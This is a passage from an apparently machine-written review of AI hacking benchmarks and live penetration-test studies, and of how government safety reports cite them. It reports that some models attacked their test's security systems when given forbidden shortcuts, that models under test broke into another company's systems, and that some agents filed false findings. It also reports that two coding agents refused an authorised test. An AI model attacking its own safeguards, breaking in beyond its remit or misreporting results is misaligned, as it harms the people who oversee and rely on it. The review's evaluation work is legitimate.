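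| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and CyAgent is the agent from Cybench. Three other systems found nothing. Claude Code and a web-testing agent called MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while still exploring the network.

Lin and colleagues designed both ARTEMIS and the scoring system, which departs from normal practice by rewarding difficult exploits over easy ones. That raises the suspicion that the scoring favored ARTEMIS, but its better version would have placed second on severity alone, and third on complexity alone or on the number of valid findings. A bigger worry is that each configuration ran only once, against ten people, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small for statistical tests. The GPT-5 version beat the professional in eighth place by 0.2 points.

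### False reports and the price of an hour

Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false findings. ARTEMIS made 11 submissions in each of its two configurations, of which two were false in one configuration and five in the other. Some were false because the agent misread a website's reply. It claimed to have logged in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at the screen would have noticed. The scoring formula does not deduct points for false reports, but a company would have to pay someone to check them.

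The GPT-5 version cost $18.21 an hour and the version with several models cost $59. Lin and colleagues compare these figures with about $60 an hour for a professional, based on the average US salary. The $59 version placed second but was barely cheaper than a professional, while the $18.21 version placed seventh. Their abstract gives second place and the $18 rate without saying that they belong to different configurations. AppSec Santa, a trade site, combined the two and reported that ARTEMIS beat nine of ten professionals at $18 an hour. The hourly rates also exclude the labour of the researcher who watched each agent and could stop it at any moment.

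### What the live network revealed

Lin and colleagues also ran the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS on Cybench. It solved 48.6% of the tasks, compared with 45.9% for GPT-5 in CyAgent, a difference they attribute to chance. On the live network, the same two combinations scored 53.2 and 19.4. ARTEMIS can work for ten hours, while on that network CyAgent stopped in just under two hours and Codex in under 20 minutes. The Cybench tasks were too short to show the value of working that long.

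The scaffold also affected whether models refused. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models as Claude Code and MAPTA, but none of them refused in ARTEMIS. A developer that tests a model's refusals in one scaffold therefore cannot assume that they will hold in another.

Real machines also have quirks that a designer might not think to include. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control tool with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS struggled with the interface, reported some minor flaws in the tool, and missed the serious one. Modern browsers would not load the control page of an old server, and the humans gave up on it, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

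When the team later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each at least once. Its main weakness therefore seems to have been noticing that a flaw was there.

Incalmo's failure on the live network is the most useful result for anyone who relies on simulated ones. It had captured targets on 37 of 40 simulated networks, but on the live network, with GPT-5 as planner, it found nothing. Lin and colleagues blame its rigid sequence of tasks. They were running a rival system and may have used it less skilfully than its makers would have, but the result fits Anthropic's warning that Incalmo would need new tools for real networks.

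ARTEMIS, however, is weaker evidence about long attacks than the size of the network suggests. Participants earned points for each flaw, not for chaining flaws to reach a distant target. The best professionals were more likely to use one break-in to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report a finding and move on. University staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked.

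So far, others seem to have cited the study more than they have adopted its approach. Trade writers quote its ranking, but Anthropic and the UK's AISI used simulated networks for the evaluations discussed here. One reason is that the university repaired every flaw before the paper appeared, so nobody can run a new model on the same target and compare the scores. Lin and colleagues hope to build copies of such networks that others can run. *AgentCyberRange*, a benchmark from June 2026, was motivated by a related concern that the shortage of open and repeatable networks makes it hard to spot new risks early.

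### Lost credentials and solved ranges

Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 and published the results in the *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy* in December 2026. Their main finding, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, is that agents often handle single stages of an attack well but lose track of passwords, sessions and routes between stages. Agents work from outdated information or assign a password to the wrong machine. They also accept plausible-looking output as proof that an action worked, as ARTEMIS did with its false logins. The reviewers say most failed attempts to move between machines result from an outdated picture of the network.

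They cite a 31% success rate for complete attacks on the PentestEval benchmark. He and colleagues cite a rate under 6% on the same benchmark for fully autonomous agents, so the 31% presumably comes from systems that were given more structure. The review treats Incalmo's 37 out of 40 as an exception. Incalmo's design may explain this, since it stores the state of the attack in a database outside the model.

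AISI's results give a very different impression. Its 32-step company network, "The Last Ones", takes human professionals about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. It was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. By late 2026, the GPT-6 models solved the harder Zero Energy range in every attempt.

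These findings conflict less than they seem to. A review of published studies describes the models available when researchers ran their experiments, and many of the 111 studies must have used models much weaker than Mythos Preview. Results also depend on the budget for computing power. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power used in a run, so each doubling brought roughly the same gain, and the institute saw no sign of a limit. Academic teams rarely have as large a budget as the institute. Incalmo's trials, for example, ended after 75 minutes.

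Observers disagree about whether the recent progress was a jump. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's AI safety agency* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. AISI shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that the new abilities were in line with long-standing trends, but his evidence was about software engineering and finding flaws, not long attacks.

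Both could be right, because steady progress on single steps can produce a sudden change in complete attacks. In a 32-step attack without retries, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 98% raises the share of completed attempts from 19% to 52%. A test of separate skills would show only the gain of three percentage points. This is a good reason to test whole networks, even though they take more work to build than puzzles.

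The remaining uncertainty is mostly about defended networks. Neither Incalmo nor ARTEMIS had to get past defenders who were trying to stop it. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on Irregular's evasion challenges than on its network attacks, which suggests that an alert defender could make a large difference. The San Bernardino reviewers want evaluators to record locked accounts, disrupted services, the alerts an agent sets off and, where a test covers it, how quickly defenders respond.

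## Tests built from real software flaws: CVE-Bench, BountyBench, CyberGym and ExploitGym

Single flaws in real software are much easier to reuse in tests than whole networks. Old versions of open-source programs stay available after developers fix the flaws, so researchers can reinstall a vulnerable version in a sealed environment and let any number of models attack it. The Illinois group did this in 2024 with 15 flaws, but kept its code private. Between March 2025 and May 2026, university teams built four benchmarks this way that others could run, each containing between 40 and 1,507 flaws.

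Real software contains no flag to find, so each team had to decide what counts as a successful attack and how a program could check for one. Because the teams chose different checks, their scores mean different things.

### Forty critical flaws in web applications

Kang's group at Illinois posted CVE-Bench as a preprint in March 2025. The researchers argued that CTF puzzles were too abstract and that their own earlier experiments had covered too few flaws and kinds of attack. They also noted that government agencies and companies were putting more effort into testing hacking agents. They thanked the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, for contributing to the benchmark's development, but didn't specify what it contributed.

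This time the group chose its flaws more systematically. It considered all the CVE entries published in a six-week period in 2024 and selected 40 critical flaws, with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10, in free, open-source web applications. It still had to leave out flaws it could not reproduce. Each flaw it included took between 5 and 24 hours of work, including writing an exploit to prove that the task was possible.

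An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as making the site unresponsive, reading a protected part of the database, or logging in as the administrator. A program running alongside the application checks for these outcomes. The agent can either receive the official description of the flaw or work without it, and the group again calls the setting without the description "zero-day".

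The check does not show which flaw the agent used. In one run, an agent was given a description of a flaw in a payroll program but got in through an easier one in the login form. AutoGPT, the general-purpose scaffold that the Vienna group had tried in 2023, did better without descriptions because it looked for easier ways in. These are still break-ins to a company that runs the software, but counting them makes the score a poor measure of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw.

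The group tested three scaffolds with GPT-4o. The paper's introduction gives the best pass at 5 with descriptions as 13%, but its results section gives 25%. The lower figure looks more likely, since *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper on hacking agents, lists 12.5% with descriptions and 10% without, which would be five flaws and four flaws respectively. The agent from Cybench succeeded on only one flaw, apparently because its design suits puzzles with a clear target better than applications it has to explore.

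The group's own team of agents now had sqlmap, one of the conventional tools that Rohlf had criticised the earlier papers for ignoring. Database reads made up 68% of the team's successful exploits when it had no description of the flaw and 30% when it had one, which the researchers attribute to sqlmap. They did not run sqlmap alone, so Rohlf's question about how much the model adds to the tool remained open.

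### CVE-Bench in OpenAI's system cards

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had used CVE-Bench and an internal set of CTF tasks in its formal risk assessment to judge whether models had reached the "High" level of cyber capability, the level below "Critical" in its framework. This gave CVE-Bench a more important role at OpenAI than Cybench had at Anthropic.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks. Less than a year earlier, GPT-4o had scored about 10%. By September, OpenAI had retired both CVE-Bench and the CTF tasks because its models had saturated them.

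OpenAI's 90% comes from the first version of the benchmark. *CyberEvolver* explains that a later audit found problems with how that version judged success, and that the Illinois group corrected them in a second version. Some of the successes might therefore not count under the second version, but the grading would have to be very bad to account for most of a rise from 10% to 90%.

### Bug bounties and dollar values

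In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each flaw matters, whereas CVE-Bench counts every flaw equally. Many software makers run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The Stanford-led team, which overlapped with Cybench's, collected 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems. Each flaw had earned a bounty, ranging from $10 to $30,485. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025.

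The team wanted a way to quantify both risk and progress, for defenders as well as attackers, so the benchmark has three kinds of task:

- In a detection task, the agent looks for a flaw without knowing what it is, and has to write an exploit that proves it exists.
- In an exploitation task, the agent receives details of the flaw and writes an exploit for it.
- In a patching task, the agent repairs the flaw.

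A flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let any user delete another user's project because the program never checked who owned the project. Zhang, Ji and colleagues count an exploit of this flaw as successful if it deletes the project in the flawed version but not in the repaired one. A patch succeeds if it blocks the known exploit and the rest of the software still works.

*BountyBench* gave ten agents up to three attempts at each task. The best scores were 12.5% for detection, 67.5% for exploitation and 90% for patching. The coding agents OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code were much better at patching than at exploitation, while the researchers' own scaffold was about equally good at both. This was encouraging for defenders, although a patch only had to stop exploits the researchers already had, so it could pass and still leave the software open to other attacks.

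Codex CLI with OpenAI's o3 model found five flaws worth $3,720 and patched 36 worth $14,152. If these totals are sums of the original bounties, the $30,485 flaw cannot be among the 36, and the agent patched 90% of the flaws but less than a third of their total value. A bounty is what a software maker chose to pay for a report, so it depends on the maker's budget as well as the seriousness of the flaw, and it may bear little relation to what an attacker could steal.

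*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes SCONE-bench, an Anthropic test that comes closer to measuring losses. Its targets are smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that control money. In a simulation with 12 recent flaws, Claude Mythos Preview stole $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model, largely because it was the only model to exploit all 12. Such totals, like bounty totals, can depend heavily on one or two high-value targets.

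BountyBench is not among the four public cyber benchmarks that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, but the CyberGym and ExploitGym papers both cite it. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, worked on all three benchmarks.

### 1,507 flaws from Google's automated testing

CVE-Bench and BountyBench each have only 40 flaws because people had to rebuild the systems by hand, so each task counts for 2.5 percentage points of the score. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) objected that small benchmarks give unstable results and that scores on old flaws reveal little about the software people use now.

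The team, all at Berkeley, avoided the manual work by using records from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source programs, feeding them huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks. For every flaw it finds, OSS-Fuzz keeps an input that triggers it and tracks whether the developers have fixed it. The records yielded 1,507 flaws in 188 projects, including widely used encryption and video software. The paper went online in June 2025. A blog post about it, *When AI Agents Learn to Hunt* (2026), lists its venue as ICLR 2026.

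In the main task, the agent receives a description of a flaw and the program's unrepaired source code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The descriptions have a median length of 24 words and the programs a median of 387,491 lines. The benchmark then runs the input on the unrepaired and repaired versions of the program, both of which contain extra checks that make the program crash when it misuses memory. The agent succeeds if only the unrepaired version crashes.

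This ties success to the assigned flaw far better than CVE-Bench's check does, and no human or model has to judge the result. But the method covers a narrower range of flaws, because it works only for errors that the extra checks can detect, mainly memory errors in C and C++ programs. Flaws in a program's logic, such as the one in Lunary, would not cause a crash.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest among the models run without extended reasoning, at 17.9%. On a random subset of 300 flaws, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds. The scaffolds had similar scores but solved different tasks, and together they solved 18.4%, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. An attacker who runs several scaffolds would therefore solve more tasks than any single scaffold's score suggests.

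The flaws and their repairs are public, so models may have seen them in training. The researchers compared success rates on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended and found no significant difference for any of four models. However, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6% (eight of 142 flaws), and a sample of that size could easily miss a moderate effect.

Unlike Cybench, CyberGym also produced evidence about software outside the test. Some of the agents' inputs crashed the repaired versions too. When the researchers investigated, they found 18 incomplete repairs by developers and nine previously unreported flaws. Developers' patches can therefore miss part of a problem, which is a reason for caution about BountyBench's 90%.

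The team then let agents search the latest versions of 431 projects without a description of any flaw. GPT-4.1 found seven unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22, including four that both models found. That brought the total to 34 zero-day vulnerabilities in the strict sense, all of which the researchers reported to the developers. They argue that CyberGym reliably indicates real ability because the model with the higher benchmark score also found more new flaws, but a comparison of only two models is weak evidence for this.

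System cards for Anthropic's Claude models and the Chinese models Kimi and GLM have included CyberGym, according to Wang and colleagues. OpenAI has also reported CyberGym scores. By June 2026, the top models had similar scores. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* lists 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work.

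*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends CyberGym to the whole sequence of finding, triggering and repairing a flaw. The preprint covers 920 flaws in 139 projects, so its range of tasks is roughly like BountyBench's, while its scale is closer to CyberGym's.

### From a crash to a working exploit

An input that crashes a program proves that a flaw exists, but most attackers want to control the program, and many flaws never allow that. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts where CyberGym stops. The agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to develop it into an exploit that runs code with privileges the attacker should not have. The paper is a May 2026 preprint by researchers at Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany, two other American universities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

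Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 520 concern ordinary programs, and many of these come from CyberGym. Another 185 concern V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 concern the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

As in a CTF competition, the agent has to capture a flag. Here, only code with the forbidden privileges can read it. Capturing the flag proves that the attack worked, but not that the agent used the assigned flaw, so a language model then checks the record of the run to determine whether it did.

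This second step leaves the two best models in the same order but widens the gap between them. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but only 157 and 120 of these, respectively, came from the assigned flaws. In the other cases, the agent usually found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. Wang, Schiller and colleagues regard finding such flaws as an important sign of ability, but leave these flags out of the main score so that models can be compared on the same flaws.

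The judges seem reliable. On 58 runs that two of the researchers had classified themselves, GPT-5.5 agreed with them every time and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In both of its mistakes, Claude accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw. Claude was also the only judge of the Mythos Preview runs, which Anthropic carried out. Mythos Preview's count of 157 may therefore be a few too high, but that error rate would not remove its lead over GPT-5.5. The paper also mentions an additional instruction file for Mythos Preview, which conflicts slightly with Cheng and colleagues' statement that all models had identical prompts.

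Other models were far behind, with GPT-5.4 succeeding on 54 tasks and none of the rest on more than 15. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on seven, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided early that a flaw could not be exploited and gave up.

All these runs had a two-hour limit, and the researchers had switched off standard defences, such as the random placement of code and data in memory. When they switched the defences on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview succeeded on only 45 of 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120. Mythos Preview solved more tasks when the researchers extended the limit to six hours.

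The companies had also turned off their safety filters for the study. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before its first action. ExploitGym measures what a model could do for someone who had bypassed the filters, or for a developer's own staff.

### Who wanted an exploitation test

Two of ExploitGym's creators have described how it began, and their account is useful evidence of who influenced whom. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that Nico Schiller's advisor at the Max Planck Institute had the idea in early February 2026, after discussions with researchers from Google. Schiller had started on a prototype when one of CyberGym's creators came to give a talk. The two teams discovered that they were planning much the same test and began working together.

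So conversations with company researchers came before at least one half of an academic project that companies later adopted. Schiller credits the idea to the advisor, and the Google researchers may only have described a problem. The Berkeley team also had its own plans, for which CyberGym was the obvious starting point. Something like ExploitGym would probably have appeared even without the discussions at Google.

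Companies became more involved as the work went on. Seven of the paper's 16 authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. According to a note in the paper, the academics designed the benchmark and the experiments, while the companies gave feedback, provided access to models and helped run some of the tests. Without that access, outsiders could not have tested Mythos Preview or switched off the filters.

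Cheng and colleagues write that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, no public exploitation benchmark was hard enough to measure it. ExploitGym and Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench came out within weeks. Work on ExploitGym had begun about two months before the announcement, so the academics were not simply responding to it, though company researchers may have seen the need for a harder test earlier.

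AI companies adopted ExploitGym quickly. In May, *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, which led the project, announced that Anthropic had used the benchmark in its evaluation suite for a Claude model. OpenAI was running it internally by July, when models under test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since adapted the benchmark, an academic test of models' capabilities, to test their behavior. It added forbidden shortcuts to the hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when it could not solve the task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

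### Which tests still separate the strongest models

| Benchmark | Best score in the original study | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | about 13%, GPT-4o | 90%, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) |
| BountyBench | 12.5% detection, 67.5% exploitation, 90% patching | – |
| CyberGym | 22.0%, GPT-5 | 85.6%, GPT-5.5-Cyber (June 2026) |
| ExploitGym | 17.5%, Claude Mythos Preview | 42.4%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |

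CVE-Bench no longer separates the best models, and CyberGym barely does, though both can still separate weaker ones. On BountyBench, patching scores were close to the maximum from the start, while detection scores had the most room for improvement.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were almost saturated, which made the two models look more alike than they were. The gap became clear only with ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

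ExploitBench, which awards partial credit for 16 steps towards control of Chrome's V8 engine, was useful only briefly. In May 2026, Mythos Preview gained full control on 21 of its 41 flaws, and no other model did so on any of them using the benchmark's standard scaffold. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspects that memory inflated this result, because in one task the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from the following year and used that. To check, the company assembled 20 more recently disclosed V8 flaws. GPT-6 Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws, so memory explains at most part of its lead.

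Strong models still get clearly different scores on ExploitGym. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and the standard GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%, a gap of almost 14 points. Their scores on CyberGym differed by less than four points. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports an ExploitGym score of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

Scores from different runs are hard to compare, however. GPT-5.5 solved 13.4% of the tasks in the original study, about half its later score. OpenAI's September tests used a revised set of 869 tasks and limited tokens instead of time. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the Claude score in OpenAI's comparison did not come from Claude Fable 5.1, the public version.

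GPT-6 Astra's score of 42.4% is also closer to the highest achievable score than it seems. Some flaws can crash a program but never give an attacker control, and the ExploitGym team did not have a working exploit for every task, whereas the Illinois group had one for every CVE-Bench task. The ExploitGym team estimates, as quoted in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, that 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable with the defences off. If so, GPT-6 Astra has already solved between 61% and 71% of the solvable tasks. Models could reach the benchmark's real maximum at a score that looks unimpressive, and testers might not notice because they don't know which tasks are impossible.

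Models are nearing the maximum scores on new public tests at a similar pace. OpenAI's September card introduced SRE-Bench, in which models must work out what programs do without their source code, and GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of its tasks within four attempts. David Slater, a co-founder of the security-testing firm Armadin, claims in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) that the firm's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 it considered those tests useless. Armadin sells an alternative to them, and ExploitGym did not yet exist, but the published scores show a similar trend.

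None of these benchmarks could provide the evidence OpenAI needed to judge whether a model met its most serious threshold, "Critical", which concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems or new kinds of attack on hardened targets. ExploitGym, for example, provides the flaw and by default removes the defences. OpenAI therefore also had its own experts test GPT-6 Astra on a current browser and an operating system, without giving it any ideas. The model found unknown flaws in both and built working exploits. It took 29 hours to break a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release.

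## How policy documents cited the research

Most officials are more likely to encounter research on exploitation agents in a summary written for governments than in the papers themselves. The main summary is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim edition came out in May 2024 as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. All three have a section on cyberattacks, so readers can trace individual papers from one edition to the next.

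Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the project. The interim edition had 75 contributors, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Its expert writers had full control of the content. The British government supplied the secretariat, which the UK's AISI hosted.

Some contributors also did the research that later editions used. Percy Liang of Stanford and Dawn Song of Berkeley were senior advisers to the interim edition. Liang later co-wrote Cybench, and Song later co-wrote CyberGym. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute belonged to the writing group and co-wrote a benchmark that appears in the charts of both full editions. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and nothing suggests that anyone promoted their own work. But it makes a citation weaker evidence of influence, because some people involved in the report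 already knew the research.

The table shows the main claims for which the three cyber sections cite six of the projects. A dash means the section does not cite the work, usually because the work did not exist yet.

| Work | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | Models can do basic hacking by themselves | Reasoning modules help models solve CTF puzzles | Models fail at long attacks |
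| Illinois website paper | Models can hack a very insecure site but cannot manage multi-step tasks | Models could do simple attacks before May 2024 | – |
| Illinois teams paper | – | Teams of agents can find unknown flaws | – |
| Cybench | – | Scores are rising, but models fail at harder puzzles | Scores are rising, and people still guide AI through operations |
| Incalmo | – | – | Models can probe test networks but fail at long attacks |
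| CyberGym | – | – | Models are good at finding flaws |

### The interim edition and the insecure website

The interim "International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI", published in May 2024, found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks in a way that favours attackers over defenders. It did predict that models would make attacks cheaper and reduce the skill attackers need.

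The section's sources include references 385 to 403. Only five of these 19 are hacking experiments. Most of the others cover insecure code written by AI assistants or AI as a tool for defenders.

The writers cite four of the experiments for the claim that models can autonomously complete basic challenges and narrow tasks "such as hacking a highly insecure website". The four are the Illinois website paper, PentestGPT, the Vienna group's *LLMs as Hackers*, and a 2024 preprint about a system called AutoAttacker. The Illinois paper fits the claim best. The Vienna agent also worked by itself, though its targets were Linux machines, not websites. PentestGPT doesn't fit, because a person carried out its suggestions.

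The phrase "a highly insecure website" fairly describes practice sites with planted flaws, but it omits the number of flaws and how often GPT-4 succeeded.

The Illinois paper is cited again as evidence that models could not do multi-step tasks that require planning further ahead. The other sources for this limit include a study of CTF puzzles by Shao and colleagues. Citing one paper for both an ability and a limit is reasonable when the results are mixed, but this limit is worded too strongly. One of GPT-4's two successes on hard flaws was a blind SQL injection, which takes many steps, and no run lasted longer than ten minutes. The experiment showed that GPT-4 was unreliable at longer attacks on websites, and it did not test anything much longer.

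Bengio's interim edition also reproduces a diagram of the Illinois attack. According to its caption, a "novice hacker" gives the model textbooks and other security information and tells it to interact with a website. The model finds an attack by trial and error and reports to the hacker. No novice took part in the experiment. University researchers chose the documents, built the scaffold and wrote the detailed prompt, and GPT-4 did far worse without their help. The diagram shows how a beginner might use such an agent once somebody else has built it. That is a plausible worry, but the paper did not measure it.

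The section does not cite the Illinois one-day paper, which was posted a month earlier and may have come out too late for the drafting. The writers warn that attackers can break into systems whose owners have not yet installed a fix, which was Kang's main argument, but they do not support the point with the paper's experiment. The paper's 87% success rate, probably the best-known number in this field, does not appear in the cyber section of either later edition.

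### Cybench in the January 2025 edition

The January 2025 assessment described the cyber risk as "growing but currently limited". It reported significant progress since May 2024 in finding and exploiting flaws, and it used Cybench more than any other academic project covered here.

The section's chart combines three sets of results. On a test based on DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for systems that find and repair flaws, OpenAI's o1 detected 79% of the flaws and GPT-4o detected 21%. The score on OpenAI's internal high-school-level CTF tasks rose from 20% to 43%, and the score on Cybench rose from 10% for Claude 3 Opus to 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

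The caption inaccurately describes the Cybench scores as "vulnerability detection rates". Cybench counts captured flags, including those from cryptography and forensics puzzles. The improvement is only three tasks out of 40, with one attempt at each, which could easily be luck. However, US AISI's repeated runs soon confirmed the general trend.

The policy writers are more careful with Cybench's other main result. They report that models without guidance solved no challenge that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes, which matches the paper. But they omit that this limit depended on the scaffold, so a policymaker who took it as the limit of the models' ability would have underestimated them.

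A nearby sentence reports that several models, alone or in pairs, performed about as well as humans who had around 35 minutes per task. That result comes from a different study, by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. The working time in that study cannot be converted into the 11 minutes that the fastest team took in a competition, or vice versa, so readers could be confused further if they compare the two figures.

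The writers also cite Cybench when they warn that success rates usually leave out near misses, which a human attacker could turn into a complete attack. For the same reason, they wanted more research on people and models attacking together. Cybench is a good source for the warning because its subtasks record partial progress.

They also noted that existing tests, including CTF challenges, did not cover complex attacks on realistic systems, and that few showed how long the same work would take a person. Cybench had only partly filled this second gap, because its first-solve times come from the fastest teams.

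### One paper before and after May 2024

In the January edition, the writers explain that models could carry out only simple attacks before May 2024, and that later research had achieved better results. As one example, they again cite PentestGPT, reporting that adding modules for step-by-step reasoning had allowed models to solve easy and medium CTF tasks.

PentestGPT appeared as a preprint in August 2023, and the interim edition cited it in May. USENIX Security published the paper in August 2024, and the January edition cites that version. Going by publication date alone, the work seems to have come after the interim edition. It therefore counts as progress since May in the January edition, although it was already part of the starting point in the interim edition.

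The writers also changed how they used the study by Shao and colleagues. In May, they cited it for what models could not do, and in January for the simple attacks that models could already do before May. Both uses can be fair, because an experiment in which a model solves some puzzles and fails at others supports either point. Counting citations therefore reveals little about what readers learned from a paper.

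The January edition balanced the academic results with evidence from companies. Google had reported that Gemini 1.5 did no better than earlier versions on its CTF tests. OpenAI rated o1 as low-risk for cybersecurity despite its better scores. Much of the evidence of what agents could do came from academic papers, but developers judged how dangerous their own models were.

### How published flaws became unknown ones

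The clearest change of meaning is in the January edition's citation of the Illinois paper *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (June 2024 preprint, reference 363). According to the edition, teams of agents can work together to find "previously unknown ('zero-day') vulnerabilities, albeit not highly complicated ones", but every flaw in the paper's tables already had an entry in the public CVE catalogue.

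The mistake developed in small steps. Fang and colleagues used "zero-day" in two loose senses. In the abstract of the later version, it means a flaw the agent didn't know about beforehand, and in the background section it means one unknown to whoever runs the system. The title gives neither definition. Someone summarising the paper for governments would naturally explain the term by its usual meaning, which is wrong here.

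The experiment ensured that the flaws were unknown to the model, but not that they were unknown to the organisations using the software or to its makers. The researchers knew every flaw in detail, because they included only those they could exploit by hand.

The verb "find" is less misleading, because the agents had no description of the flaws and had to locate them, although the paper describes its subject as exploitation and not detection. In one run, an agent exploited a flaw that was not in the CVE entry. This is the closest the paper comes to an unknown flaw, but the researchers do not report whether anyone had noticed it before.

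The January edition's glossary defines a zero-day vulnerability as an "undiscovered or unpatched" flaw, which is broad enough to include one-day vulnerabilities. The Illinois flaws could qualify as zero-days under that definition, but they were already known.

The same section uses "previously unknown" correctly for a flaw that Google's Big Sleep agent discovered in SQLite, a widely used database program, so the edition was right to conclude that AI could find new flaws. But Big Sleep found its flaw by reading source code, while the Illinois agents attacked running websites from the outside and exploited published flaws without being given a description. Neither project showed an agent breaking into a running system through a flaw that nobody knew about, which is what the sentence about teams of agents suggests.

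This difference affects what defenders should do, since quick updates protect against published flaws but not unknown ones. An official who read the paper's tables would have worried mainly about slow patching, while one who read only the summary might have concluded that patching was no longer enough.

### The February 2026 edition

The third edition does not repeat the claim about teams of agents. Its cyber section cites neither BountyBench nor any of the Illinois papers, even though OpenAI was using one of them, CVE-Bench, in its formal risk assessments at the time.

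The writers now saw strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in their operations. They were unsure whether this had increased the number or severity of attacks. They concluded that AI could automate more and more parts of an attack but could not yet carry out a whole attack by itself.

Academic benchmarks still supply much of the evidence about what models can do. A chart shows how the best scores changed over time on four tests, including Cybench and CyberGym. Its caption accurately describes CyberGym as a test of whether models can trigger known flaws in real software, but the main text cites it as evidence that AI is especially good at discovering flaws. In additional experiments reported in the CyberGym paper, agents did find unknown flaws, which is some evidence for this claim. However, the scores in the chart come from the main task, in which the agent receives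 a description of the flaw, so rising scores do not by themselves show that models are getting better at discovery.

One citation of Cybench is harder to defend. The writers cite it for the observation that people still guide AI through cyber operations by setting the strategy, dividing the work into smaller tasks and stepping in after errors. Cybench imitates only the division into smaller tasks. The researchers wrote these subtasks in advance, and nobody worked alongside the agent during a run. The mixed results also don't clearly show that this guidance helped.

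### Old evidence for a current limit

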